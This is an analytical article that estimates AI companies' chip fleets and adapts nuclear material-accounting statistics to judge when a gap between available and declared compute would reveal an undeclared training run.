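A chip maker records a sale when it delivers the chips, sometimes to a company that assembles servers rather than to the final customer. Someone still has to build the servers, ship them and install them in a data centre. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, disclosed in 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year it cut the time to weeks. There is little other detailed evidence. Epoch AI assumes a delay of 1.5 to 6 months.

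Even a short delay between the sale of chips and their use matters when the stock is growing fast. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a three-month delay means that 26% of the capacity sold so far is not yet running, and a six-month delay means 45%. Adjusting for the delay reduces Google's estimated fleet at the end of 2025 from 5.0 million H100-equivalents owned to 3.4 million in operation, a difference almost as large as OpenAI's whole fleet.

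An average delay can also mislead if some chips wait much longer than others. Epoch AI gives an extreme case in which two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest go into use almost at once. If the total stock triples each year, 56% of all chips sold are running at any time. A reviewer who applied a one-year delay to every chip would estimate 33%. Problems with one product can also make delays uneven across the industry. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly held up many GB200 installations for months.

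This delay mainly affects estimates based on chip purchases. OpenAI's power figure already describes its capacity on a given date, so the delay only affects the estimated mix of old and new chips. Contract announcements are a worse guide to current capacity than chip sales. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that by 30 June 2026 Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. None of that capacity could have contributed to a training run in the first half of the year.

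### Models on a partner's cloud

Anthropic pays for the chips that cloud companies use to sell its models, and it records the customers' full payments as revenue. OpenAI does not pay for the chips used to sell its models this way. It recorded only its 20% share of Microsoft's sales as revenue, and it has received no share since a renegotiation in April 2026. Answering a customer's question may take the same amount of computation for either company's model, but that computation appears only in Anthropic's accounts.

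The amounts are uncertain. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that these chips would add about 25% to OpenAI's fleet, and at most 50%. The September estimate of 10% for Anthropic is based on the $360 million it reportedly paid its cloud partners as their share of revenue in 2025. The partners received about half the gross margin on sales made through them. If that margin was between 40% and 80%, they kept 20% to 40% of the revenue, so the sales totalled between $0.9 billion and $1.8 billion.

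Epoch AI settled on roughly $1 billion, near the bottom of this range, but Anthropic's projected gross margin of 40% for the year suggests a figure near the top. At $1.8 billion, partner sales would be 40% of Anthropic's revenue and would take about 16% of its total compute, if every dollar of sales needed the same amount of compute. That share also depends on how Anthropic splits its compute between research and inference. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that serving customers took less than a third of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026.

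In Epoch AI's main estimates, Anthropic's fleet was 68% as large as OpenAI's. The figure falls to 55% if chips running partner-hosted models are included for both companies, and to 62% if they are excluded for both. A reviewer of training compute should normally exclude these chips, because the developer may be unable to move them to training. They are also easy to count twice. In May, Epoch AI thought they would add about 25% to Anthropic's total, but in its September method it treats them as already included.

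### Google and Meta

Because Google's and Meta's AI laboratories share chips with the rest of the company, outsiders mostly have to guess how many each laboratory gets.

Google's finance chief has said about half of the company's machine learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025. The cloud half includes chips rented to other companies and business customers' use of Google DeepMind's Gemini models. The internal half covers DeepMind's research and consumer products, as well as advertising, search and maps. Epoch AI assigns DeepMind 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half, or 46% overall, with a range of 32% to 67%.

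Some of the evidence for these percentages depends on estimates for other laboratories. Epoch AI reasons that business use of Gemini probably took less than 1 million H100-equivalents, because Anthropic had a larger share of the business market and probably had less than that amount of total inference capacity. If the estimate for Anthropic is too low, this upper limit for DeepMind's Gemini may be too low as well.

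Outsiders can also estimate Google DeepMind's research fleet from the accounts of Google's parent company, Alphabet. In 2025, Alphabet spent $16.8 billion on "Alphabet-level activities", most of it for shared AI research. The total includes salaries, legal costs and philanthropy, so the amount spent on chips is unknown. If half went to chips at just under $1 per H100-equivalent hour, DeepMind had roughly 1 million H100-equivalents for research alone. Epoch AI thinks this estimate may be too high.

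SemiAnalysis has estimated that about 40% of Google's capacity went to DeepMind's training. That is hard to reconcile with half going to Cloud, because the remaining 10% would have to cover Gemini's consumer products and all of Google's other internal uses of AI.

The evidence on Meta is weaker still. Meta had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 and used much of this capacity to select posts and advertisements. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI laboratory had a median share of 52%, with a range of 33% to 81%, and calls the choice "vibe-sy". That range corresponds to 570,000 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's sources include remarks on a podcast that 50–60% of Meta's chips went to recommendation systems.

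Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business rather than generative AI. But core business also includes spending unrelated to AI, so the statement doesn't rule out a large share for the laboratory. Suppose 70% of the total went to AI and 51% to core business. If all the non-AI spending was for core business, recommendation systems received only 21% of the total, or 30% of the AI spending.

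Even the number of chips each parent company owns is an estimate, because analysts have to divide Nvidia's sales among its customers. In its chip ownership data, Epoch AI failed to subtract Oracle's chips from the "Other" category, and correcting the error in April removed about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5% of the world total (*Changelog*, 2026).

### What SpaceX's filing settled

SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, filed for a stock-market listing in May 2026. According to the filing, its Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 data centres near Memphis have a combined capacity of about 1.0 GW. Outsiders can use the filing and other company statements to count the fleet directly. Colossus 1 and the first phase of Colossus 2 provide 554,000 H100-equivalents, and SpaceX's own laboratory probably used all of them until May 2026. This is why SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval of the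 five.

In the filing, SpaceX reported its capacity for 31 March 2026 but not for the end of 2025, so it is unclear from the filing when the second phase of Colossus 2 came online. That phase adds 278,000 H100-equivalents, increasing capacity by half. From satellite images, Epoch AI judged that it was not yet running in January, but gave a one-in-three chance that part of it was working by 31 December. The median for SpaceXAI was 615,000 in the launch article and 635,000 in the methodology.

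SpaceX's rented capacity is also unclear. The filing combined cloud rental with other infrastructure costs and gave only the increase from 2024 to 2025, about $1.8 billion. Epoch AI estimated that other sites and clouds provided 30,000 to 120,000 H100-equivalents, a small part of the fleet despite the wide range.

SpaceX also disclosed that Anthropic agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee while capacity grew in May and June 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Either company may end the agreement with 90 days' notice. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the figures to Techopedia. Less is public about Anthropic's largest suppliers. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the Google and Amazon deals appear in those companies' filings only as part of larger totals.

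But the passage doesn't give the number of chips, so we have to estimate it from a rental price. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, which is about $4.50 per H100-equivalent hour if the chips are Blackwells. At that price, Anthropic's $15 billion a year would pay for about 380,000 H100-equivalents. That fits Epoch AI's report that Anthropic is renting all of Colossus 1, which has about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, which would supply the other 100,000. At $2 per hour, the same payment would cover about 860,000, which is far too many if Epoch AI's report is right.

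These deals also make the sites harder to use as evidence, because a satellite image can show that a building is complete but not which company is using the chips inside. By mid-2026 the two Colossus sites had grown to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, of which at most about 1.1 million were still available to SpaceXAI.

### New figures since September

Anthropic's stock-market filing in October replaced press reports of its spending with the company's own figures. In November, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) used these figures to compare Anthropic with OpenAI, whose spending was growing threefold a year. The new totals are more reliable, but converting them into a number of chips has become harder. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that $5.0 billion of one quarter's spending went to short-term capacity, which cost more than capacity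 under longer contracts.

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in that quarter. At $1.60 per H100-equivalent hour, that would pay for an average fleet of about 2.8 million H100 equivalents. If the short-term half of the spending instead bought compute at $4.50 an hour, the price in Google's agreement with SpaceX, the fleet would be about 1.9 million. An outsider who knows the exact bill but not the contract prices could therefore overestimate the fleet by almost half.

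Epoch AI estimated in November that Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. That capacity was twice the previous quarter's total and more than half that of Google's estimated TPU fleet at the end of 2025. An estimate of Google's operating fleet at the end of September 2026 therefore depends heavily on how many of those chips were still waiting to be installed.

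## How large must a difference be before it can be detected?

An undeclared training run of 10^26 FLOP would have used about 0.5% of a year's capacity on OpenAI's fleet as it stood at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of that fleet could easily be 25% too high or too low. To judge whether a residual is meaningful, a reviewer has to work out how the errors in the expected compute combine and how far the residual must exceed them.

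### How errors combine

The standard deviation measures the typical size of an error. If errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, 90% of them lie within 1.645 standard deviations of zero. Estimating the cost of a training run involves multiplying and dividing uncertain numbers, so it is easier to work with their logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. If the errors are independent, the reviewer finds the combined standard deviation by squaring the standard deviations of the logarithms, adding the squares and taking the square root.

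Denain and Wu assume that pre-training utilisation and the hourly price are lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow a normal distribution. They place the 10th and 90th percentiles at 15% and 35% for utilisation, and at $1.50 and $3.00 for the price. These percentiles are 2.56 standard deviations apart, so the standard deviations are:

- utilisation: ln(0.35 ÷ 0.15) ÷ 2.56 = 0.33
- price: ln(3.00 ÷ 1.50) ÷ 2.56 = 0.27
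- cost: √(0.33² + 0.27²) = 0.43

The 90% interval for the cost is from about half to about twice the central estimate, because e^(1.645 × 0.43) is about 2. For the invented developer's training run of 5×10^25 FLOP, the central estimate is $130 million and the interval is about $64 million to $263 million.

The 10th and 90th percentiles of the cost are a factor of 3 apart. Combining the extreme values of both inputs gives a factor of 4.7, which exaggerates the uncertainty because the two inputs are unlikely to both be extreme in the same direction.

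The largest error has the most effect on the detectable difference. Learning the exact contract price reduces the factor from 2 to 1.7, whereas an additional 15% uncertainty in the FLOP count raises it from 2 to only 2.1. Price and utilisation may also be correlated, since a cluster with a faster network may cost more per hour and achieve higher utilisation. The two errors then partly cancel, and a correlation of 0.5 reduces the factor from 2 to about 1.65.

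Errors can also cancel when a reviewer adds up several models. If a developer released ten models of equal cost and the errors were independent, the total would be accurate to within about 23%. But Denain and Wu use the same utilisation and price for all models, so errors in those values don't cancel, and the total is still uncertain by a factor of 2.

### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors have long had to decide when a residual is too large to ignore. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, checks that countries do not divert uranium or plutonium from civilian plants to weapons. In its 2022 safeguards glossary, it defines material unaccounted for (MUF) as the difference between the amount a plant should hold according to its records and the amount that staff find when they measure it:

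MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, adds 700 kg, removes 690 kg and measures 106 kg at the end. It should have 110 kg, so its MUF is 4 kg.

If the material comes in countable items, such as fuel assemblies, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and inspectors should investigate any other value. For powders and liquids, some MUF is normal because every measurement has an error. The IAEA expects the standard deviation of a balance to be 0.2% at uranium enrichment plants, 1% at plants that extract plutonium from used fuel, and 25% at separate waste stores.

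Chip-hours are like fuel assemblies to an auditor who can count the chips, but like powders or liquids to an outsider who has to estimate how many there are. Nobody can store a chip-hour, so there is no opening or closing stock, and the counterpart of MUF is the available chip-hours minus all declared uses.

Inspectors then need an investigation threshold. If they set it at 1.645 standard deviations, an honest plant will exceed it 5% of the time, which is the false alarm rate. A plant that has lost exactly that amount will exceed it only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. To have a 95% chance of detection, the loss must be another 1.645 standard deviations larger:

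smallest reliably detectable loss = 3.29 × standard deviation

Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, writes that the IAEA once used this formula to state what its accounting could detect. Marvin Miller of MIT applied it to Japan's Rokkasho plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. With a measurement uncertainty of 1%, the smallest loss that could be reliably detected was 246 kg of plutonium a year. The IAEA's goal was to detect 8 kg, which is roughly enough for one weapon and about 0.1% of the plant's yearly throughput. Lyman writes that the IAEA has apparently stopped using the formula as a standard, and suggests that this could be a way to hide how poor the accounting was.

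A reviewer can apply the same multiplier to the cost of a training run. Suppose the reviewer knows exactly what the run cost and compares that with the cost expected from its reported FLOP. With a standard deviation of 0.43 in the logarithm, the true FLOP would have to be about four times the reported figure for the reviewer to have a 95% chance of noticing. If the reviewer also knew the contract price, the factor would be about three.

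### The detection limit for a fleet like OpenAI's

The following calculation is original, though it takes its fleet estimate from Epoch AI and its method from nuclear accounting. It makes four assumptions:

- The fleet stays at 1.74 million H100-equivalents for a full year, which gives 15.2 billion chip-hours.
- The undeclared run uses 16-bit numbers at 35% utilisation, so 10^26 FLOP takes 80 million chip-hours, or 0.5% of the total.
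- Errors follow a normal distribution, and the reviewer accepts 5% false alarms and 5% misses.
- The developer declares all its other uses accurately, so the only error is in the reviewer's estimate of the fleet's chip-hours.

Epoch AI's 90% interval, 1.25 million to 2.19 million, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 17%.

| Standard deviation of the fleet's chip-hours | Smallest reliably detectable gap | Chip-hours | FLOP at 35% utilisation |
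|---|---|---|---|
| 17% (outside estimate) | 56% of the fleet | 8.5 billion | 1.1×10^28 |
| 5% | 16% | 2.5 billion | 3×10^27 |
| 1% (good metering) | 3.3% | 500 million | 6×10^26 |
| 0.16% | 0.5% | 80 million | 10^26 |
| 0.016% | 0.05% | 8 million | 10^25 |

An outsider could reliably detect a gap only if it took up about half the fleet or more, which is enough capacity for about a hundred runs of 10^26 FLOP. Assuming a normal distribution puts the threshold at 56% of the true fleet, but that is a rough approximation for such a wide interval. Doing the calculation with logarithms puts it at 43%, so the threshold can't be stated more precisely than "about half".

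With metering accurate to 1%, an auditor could detect a gap of 3.3%, or 6×10^26 FLOP. Detecting a single run of 10^26 FLOP would require metering accurate to 0.16%, slightly better than the IAEA expects of a uranium enrichment plant. Detecting a run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would require metering accurate to 0.016%.

Other reasonable assumptions change the run's share by about a factor of two. OpenAI's fleet grew quickly during 2025, and if the growth was steady, the fleet averaged only about 0.9 million H100-equivalents. A run of 10^26 FLOP would then have taken about 1% of the year's chip-hours. Utilisation of 18%, which Reflection reported for Beam, would also double the share, while 8-bit training at 35% of the higher rated speed would halve it. Epoch AI defines H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed, so the calculation also assumes that the chips' 16-bit speeds are in the same proportions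 as their 8-bit speeds.

### Accepting more false alarms

The reviewer can lower the detection limit by accepting more false alarms or more misses. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA gave 5% or less as the usual false alarm rate and called a 90% chance of detection "high". The 2022 edition gives 1% as an example of a suitable false alarm rate. Lyman argues that inspectors should tolerate more false alarms, as people do at airports, because failing to detect stolen plutonium would be so serious.

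| False alarm rate | Chance of detection | Multiple of the standard deviation | Detection limit with 1% metering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 3.97 | 7.5×10^26 FLOP |
| 5% | 95% | 3.29 | 6.2×10^26 FLOP |
| 5% | 90% | 2.93 | 5.6×10^26 FLOP |
| 20% | 95% | 2.49 | 4.7×10^26 FLOP |
| 5% | 50% | 1.64 | 3.1×10^26 FLOP |

Raising the false alarm rate from 1% to 20% lowers the detection limit by 37%, but it means investigating one honest report in five. Halving the measurement error lowers the limit by 50% without adding false alarms.

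### Errors in the declared uses

So far we have considered error only in the estimate of fleet size. In practice, the reviewer may also doubt the developer's figures for how it used the chips and replace one with an estimate.

Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, a guide from a US government laboratory, shows how to combine errors in a balance. Because a balance adds and subtracts quantities, the reviewer first converts each percentage error into an amount, then squares and adds the amounts. The invented developer had 876 million chip-hours and recorded 350 million for inference. If the reviewer counts the fleet to within 1% and estimates inference from customer traffic to within 10%, the standard deviation of the residual is:

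√((876 × 1%)² + (350 × 10%)²) = √(8.8² + 35²) = 36 million chip-hours

The detection limit is 3.29 times that, or 119 million chip-hours. At 35% utilisation, this is 1.5×10^26 FLOP, three times the compute the developer reported for the run. Counting the fleet perfectly would lower the limit only to 115 million chip-hours, whereas halving the error in the inference estimate would lower it to 64 million.

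These statistics cover measurement errors but not mistakes in the records. IAEA (1982), a manual on safeguards statistics, assumes the recorded data contain no mistakes and relies on other checks to make that assumption reasonable. If an analyst does not know that a data centre exists, its chips are missing from both the estimate and the standard deviation.

A dishonest operator can also exploit the detection limit by removing material and relying on measurement uncertainty to hide the loss, which the IAEA calls "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for). The operator may also reduce the MUF by recording false discards or corrections, known as "MUF tuners", which work only if inspectors do not verify them. An AI developer could record false idle time or failed jobs in the same way.

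### Random error and bias

Collecting data for longer reduces random error, because readings that are too high offset readings that are too low. It does not reduce bias, an error that stays the same from one reading to the next. If each month's total has a random error of r and every month shares a bias of b, the relative error of the total for n months is:

√(r² ÷ n + b²)

With a random error of 5% in each month's figure and a bias of 1%, the combined error is 5.1% after one month, 1.8% after a year and 1.1% after 100 months. It never falls below 1%. For a fleet the size of OpenAI's, a 1% bias amounts to 152 million chip-hours a year, almost enough for two training runs of 10^26 FLOP each.

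The IAEA notes that an operator can estimate bias by measuring an object whose true value is known. Similarly, a data centre operator could run a test job with a known amount of computation and compare that amount with the meter reading. Some bias may remain if real workloads behave differently from the test.

Bias can be hard to resolve, as it was at a Japanese plant that made plutonium fuel. According to Lyman, powder had been sticking to the equipment since the plant started up in 1988, and by 1994 the MUF had grown to about 69 kg of plutonium. Staff could measure the powder in place, but bias contributed to an overall uncertainty of about 15%, so the IAEA could not rule out that 8 kg was missing. More readings from the same instruments would not have removed the bias. The operator shut the plant down and spent $100 million to clean out and replace equipment. In November 1996, it announced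 that the MUF was below 10 kg.

### Tests on successive periods

A reviewer who receives monthly figures could test each month separately, but with a 5% false alarm rate each month, 46% of honest developers would trigger at least one alarm in a year. To keep the yearly rate at 5%, the reviewer would have to raise the monthly threshold from 1.645 to about 2.63 standard deviations.

Another option is to add up the residuals and test the running total. Sandia National Laboratories' *CuMUF* explains that this detects slow losses well if they begin early in the sequence, but less well if they begin later. By then, the total already contains random errors from many months without a loss.

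Dividing a year into shorter periods does not make a slow loss easier to find. The statisticians Avenhaus and Jaech showed that the best test for a loss spread over a fixed period is a single balance for the whole period. According to Sandia National Laboratories, later work found the same when measurements also contained systematic errors.

Suppose random error gives a fleet's yearly total a standard deviation of 1%, so each monthly total has one of about 3.5%. If the developer hides 3.3% of its chip-hours every month, a yearly test has a 95% chance of detecting it. Twelve monthly tests with the same overall false alarm rate together have only a 44% chance.

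The result does not apply to sudden losses, and a large training run usually takes less than a year. If the developer uses the same number of hidden chip-hours within three months, the run takes up 13% of the fleet in each of those months. The monthly tests would then detect it more than 99% of the time and show when it took place.

Page's test is a compromise between testing single months and testing the running total. Sandia National Laboratories' *Page’s trend test* gives the formula:

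new score = the larger of 0 and (previous score + this month's residual − k)

The reviewer investigates when the score exceeds a threshold, h. Raising h reduces false alarms but delays detection. The value of k should be about half the monthly loss the reviewer wants to detect, with both measured in standard deviations. A small k is better for detecting slow losses and a large k for sudden ones, so a reviewer might run two tests with different settings.

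In the following invented example, undeclared chip use begins in month 4. The reviewer has set k at 0.5 and h at 3.5, and all figures are in monthly standard deviations.

| Month | Residual | Running total | Page's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.7 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 1.2 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
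| 8 | 1.5 | 6.4 | 4.0 |

No single month reaches even the lower threshold of 1.645, but Page's score passes 3.5 in month 8. The score cannot fall below zero, so the negative residual in month 2 does not offset the later positive ones as it does in the running total.

These thresholds assume that errors in different months are independent, but a reviewer who overestimates the fleet in January will probably overestimate it in February too. Sandia National Laboratories describes a way to convert such residuals into an independent series, which in effect tests only the part of each residual that earlier months do not predict. As the reviewer learns how the errors are related, the chance of detection often rises, and it becomes easier to distinguish a new use of chips from a steady bias. But undeclared use that began before the first month and never changed would look the same as bias.

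Even accounting that works can detect a loss too late. At the Thorp reprocessing plant in England, a broken pipe leaked solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium. Lyman reports that the loss grew for eight months before anyone noticed. The plant's accounting staff found the first sign in March 2005, ahead of the safety instruments, several of which were not working properly. A yearly compute balance might not detect an undeclared run until after the developer had released the model.

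### Why the check is sharper for small fleets

Nuclear accounting is less sensitive at large plants because the same percentage error hides more material. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) puts typical residuals at reprocessing plants at 0.5% to 1% of throughput. At a pilot plant that handles 80 tonnes of used fuel a year, this is 4 to 8 kg of plutonium a year, so an operator could divert enough for a weapon in about a year without detection. At some large commercial plants, with ten times the capacity, it would take about a month.

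A run of 10^26 FLOP likewise takes about 80 million H100-hours at 35% utilisation, whatever the size of the developer.

| Fleet, in H100-equivalents | Share of a year's chip-hours for 10^26 FLOP | Standard deviation needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 92% | 28% |
| 20,000 | 46% | 14% |
| 100,000 | 9% | 2.8% |
| 1.74 million | 0.5% | 0.16% |

If outsiders could estimate every fleet as well as they can estimate OpenAI's, they could reliably detect an undeclared run of this size only at developers with fewer than about 16,000 H100-equivalents.

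For the smallest developers, the total budget may rule out a large run without a statistical test. At Denain and Wu's median price of $2.12 per chip-hour, MiniMax's $141 million for a year of research compute would pay for about 66 million chip-hours, too few for a 10^26 FLOP run at 35% utilisation. Even at $1.50, the run would have taken 85% of the chip-hours MiniMax could afford.

A run of 10^25 FLOP would be much harder to rule out. It needs only 8 million chip-hours, or 12% of MiniMax's total at the median price. The uncertainty in the price alone has a standard deviation of about 27%. To rule out the run, the reviewer would need to know MiniMax's contract price and measure the rest of its compute use to within about 4%.

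A reviewer of a large developer can get some of the same advantage by treating each data centre as a separate fleet. If an undeclared run takes place entirely on a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, the reviewer needs a precision of 2.8% for that cluster, compared with 0.16% for a fleet as large as OpenAI's. The developer could spread the run across many sites, however, and Sandia National Laboratories warns that dividing up the balance does not make a loss spread in this way easier to detect.

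## What can an unexplained difference mean?

A residual above the investigation threshold shows that two figures disagree, and the mistake may be the reviewer's. The possible explanations fall into five groups:

- measurement: the reviewer assumed the wrong price, utilisation or fleet size
- timing: the developer has paid for chips that aren't running yet, or has trained models it hasn't released
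- scope: the reviewer counted work that the reporting rule leaves out, or the reverse
- ordinary activity: the chips ran experiments, abandoned runs or synthetic data generation, or stood idle as spares
- misreporting: the developer put work under the wrong heading, did not declare a run or did not record some of its capacity

Each explanation should also change another ratio, which helps the reviewer narrow the list before asking for documents. In the table, a report looks low if it is lower than expected or leaves chip-hours unexplained.

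| Explanation | Report looks | Other ratio that should move | Document that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement: wrong price | Low or high | Implied price differs from the assumed price | Cloud contracts and invoices |
| Measurement: wrong utilisation | Low or high | The run's implied utilisation differs from the assumed value | Speed logs from the run |
| Measurement: wrong fleet size | Low or high | Every use's share of the fleet shifts by the same factor | Chip inventory and leases |
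| Timing: chips not yet running | Low | Spending per running chip rises, then falls back | Data-centre handover records |
| Timing: model not yet released | Low | Final runs' share recovers in a later period | Dated job records, later reports |
| Scope: rule excludes some work | Low | Implied utilisation falls if the hours include that work | The developer's compute calculation |
| Scope: report includes work on other companies' chips | High | Implied utilisation is impossibly high | Documentation of the original model |
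| Ordinary activity: experiments, abandoned runs | Low | Other research takes a larger share of chip-hours | Job records, saved weights |
| Ordinary activity: synthetic data | Low | Inference grows faster than customer traffic | Generation logs, data-set records |
| Ordinary activity: idle chips | Low | Electricity per available chip-hour falls | Scheduling and maintenance records |
| Misreporting: wrong heading | Low | Chip-hours per customer answer or per experiment rise | Job records matched to customer billing |
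| Misreporting: undeclared run | Low | One category grows without matching output | Job and network records |
| Misreporting: unrecorded capacity | Low, or high if the report includes its work | Chip purchases and electricity exceed declared chip-hours | Suppliers' and utilities' records |

If the hypothetical developer declares only 700 million chip-hours, its implied price per chip-hour rises from $2 to $2.50. Its electricity use can help show whether it paid more than expected or left out 176 million chip-hours. Each H100 and its share of the server draw 1,450 watts at full power, so 700 million chip-hours would take about 1,000 gigawatt-hours and 876 million would take about 1,270.

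### Honest explanations

Price errors can be large. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs rose from 48% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 to 58% in the third, according to the Chinese outlet 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). Part of that rise came from expensive short-term capacity rather than additional chips.

Even a correct count of a company's chips may overstate the largest training run the company could do if its data centres cannot work together. Constantin (2026) reported in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that SpaceX had trouble with network delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres, and that it rented the site to Anthropic.

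Erben and colleagues write that an estimate of training compute from hardware and one from a model's size and data can differ by up to a factor of 2. A developer could calculate 7×10^24 FLOP by one method and 1.4×10^25 by the other, on opposite sides of the EU threshold, without having done anything wrong. If the estimates differ by a factor of between 2 and 10, the reviewer has a reason to ask for the inputs to both calculations. Erben and colleagues would treat a larger gap as evidence of non-compliance. Agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence of accurate reporting than it seems, because both use information from the developer.

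Outsiders' own expectations may also be wrong. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote in December 2026 that people often overestimate the compute used to train the company's models, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese outlet 机器之心.

Timing matters more when spending grows quickly. At the fourfold yearly growth that You found for Anthropic, spending rises by 41% each quarter. A reviewer who compares a training run with spending from one quarter too late would understate the run's share of spending by 29%. For OpenAI, whose spending grew threefold a year, the same mistake would understate the share by 24%.

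Models that a developer has trained but not released have a similar effect. For example, 机器之心 describes three internal Anthropic models, dated August, September and November 2026, that the company had not released by early December. A true timing difference eventually reverses, when the new chips start work or the model appears in a later report. If the developer never releases the model, the run becomes part of its ordinary research, and the reviewer should ask for the job records instead of waiting.

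Deciding which compute to count is hardest for synthetic data. Erben and colleagues list three uses of compute: training the model that writes the data, running it to produce the data, and training the new model on the result. A reviewer and a developer may honestly count different ones. The compute used to produce the data also depends on how many samples the developer throws away. Keeping the best 1 in 100 takes ten times as much generation per retained example as keeping the best 1 in 10, but the finished data set is the same size either way. UltraFeedback, a public data set of preferences between answers, drew on 17 models, many of them with undisclosed compute, so nobody outside the companies concerned could calculate the total compute used to make it.

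Ordinary idle time can account for a lot of capacity. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an invented example of a compute disclosure in which 7% of the total is idle, including spare chips, downtime and new racks that have not started work. On a fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025, 7% would be about 1.1 billion chip-hours a year, enough for 13 runs of 10^26 FLOP each at 35% utilisation. That much idle time would be unremarkable, but it is enough that a reviewer should want maintenance and scheduling records.

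Honest developers may disagree about which chip-hours count as training. Dean and Larsen count the answers a model generates during reinforcement learning as internal inference. If the final training run is defined to include post-training, the same work counts as training. The difference is large for a model like Reflection's Beam, whose reinforcement learning used about four-fifths of its chips to generate answers. Two developers with identical job records could report very different amounts of inference, so the reviewer has to ask for their definitions before comparing shares.

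### Misreporting

Erben and colleagues describe how a developer might avoid its obligations by reporting too little compute for a model or by not declaring a large run. Either one appears in the records as work under the wrong heading, a run with no entry of its own, or chips missing from the inventory. Each of these can also happen by accident. An engineer may mislabel a job, or a team may rent a cluster without telling the people who prepare the report. The size of an unexplained difference therefore does not show whether it was deliberate.

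Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies publish how they divide their compute. Auditors would then check that the compute they can see is divided as claimed, and that the company has no other compute. These checks correspond to an accountant's tests of classification and completeness. An undeclared run can fail the classification test if its chips are in the inventory, or the completeness test if they are not.

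### Why totals cannot reveal a wrong heading

Suppose staff move x chip-hours of training to other research. The total is then:

(final training − x) + (other research + x) + inference + idle

The two x's cancel, so the total is the same for any value of x. The invented developer's declared figures could describe any of the following situations, in millions of chip-hours:

| What actually happened | Final training | Other research | Inference | Idle | Total | Final training's share of research compute |
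|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The declared figures are correct | 40 | 400 | 350 | 86 | 876 | 9% |
| Staff recorded 50 million training hours as other research | 90 | 350 | 350 | 86 | 876 | 20% |
| Staff recorded 50 million training hours as inference | 90 | 400 | 300 | 86 | 876 | 18% |

The cloud bill and the chip count fit all of these equally well. At 35% utilisation, 90 million chip-hours is about 1.1×10^26 FLOP, more than twice the reported 5×10^25 and above California's threshold. Measuring the fleet more accurately would not help, because the residual would still be zero even if a reviewer knew the exact total. Comparing totals shows only whether everything is accounted for, which is also why WorldCom's total payments did not reveal its false asset entries.

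Comparing a developer's shares with those of other companies gives some evidence about classification, but normal shares vary too much for it to be a strong test. Final runs took between 9.6% and 22.6% of research spending at the companies that Denain and Wu studied. The invented developer's declared 9% is just below that range, and the true 18% or 20% would be inside it. A reviewer who saw only the 9% could not tell whether the developer had mislabelled half its training or had run more experiments than MiniMax. Inference shares are no easier to judge from outside. The developer's declared share is 40%, and its true share in the last case is 34%. Neither would stand out, because inference took about 5% of compute spending at Z.ai in early 2025 and roughly half of OpenAI's compute that year.

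The reviewer can do better with an estimate specific to this developer. If customer traffic predicts inference with a standard deviation of 10%, the expected figure in the last case is 300 million chip-hours, give or take 30 million. A threshold with a 5% false alarm rate would then flag the declared 350 million about half the time. This method wouldn't help with hours recorded as research, because experiments have no customer traffic to count.

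Comparing a developer only with its own earlier figures may be unreliable. Brazel told NC State that in his work on financial fraud, benchmarks drawn only from a company's own statements varied in usefulness over the 20 years studied and sometimes did not work at all. Growth across the industry was a better benchmark, but using it requires more comparable companies than a compute reviewer has.

### Reports that exceed the fleet's capacity

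Reported compute can also be too high for the developer's known chips. Suppose a small developer had 2,000 H100s for six months and reports 4×10^25 FLOP. Those 8.8 million chip-hours could deliver at most 3.1×10^25 FLOP at the 16-bit rated speed. Training in 8-bit numbers would raise the maximum to 6.2×10^25 FLOP, but the developer would have needed 64% utilisation, well above the published figures for large runs. The reviewer can conclude, without knowing any normal shares, that the reported compute and the record of the fleet cannot both be complete and accurate for the same work.

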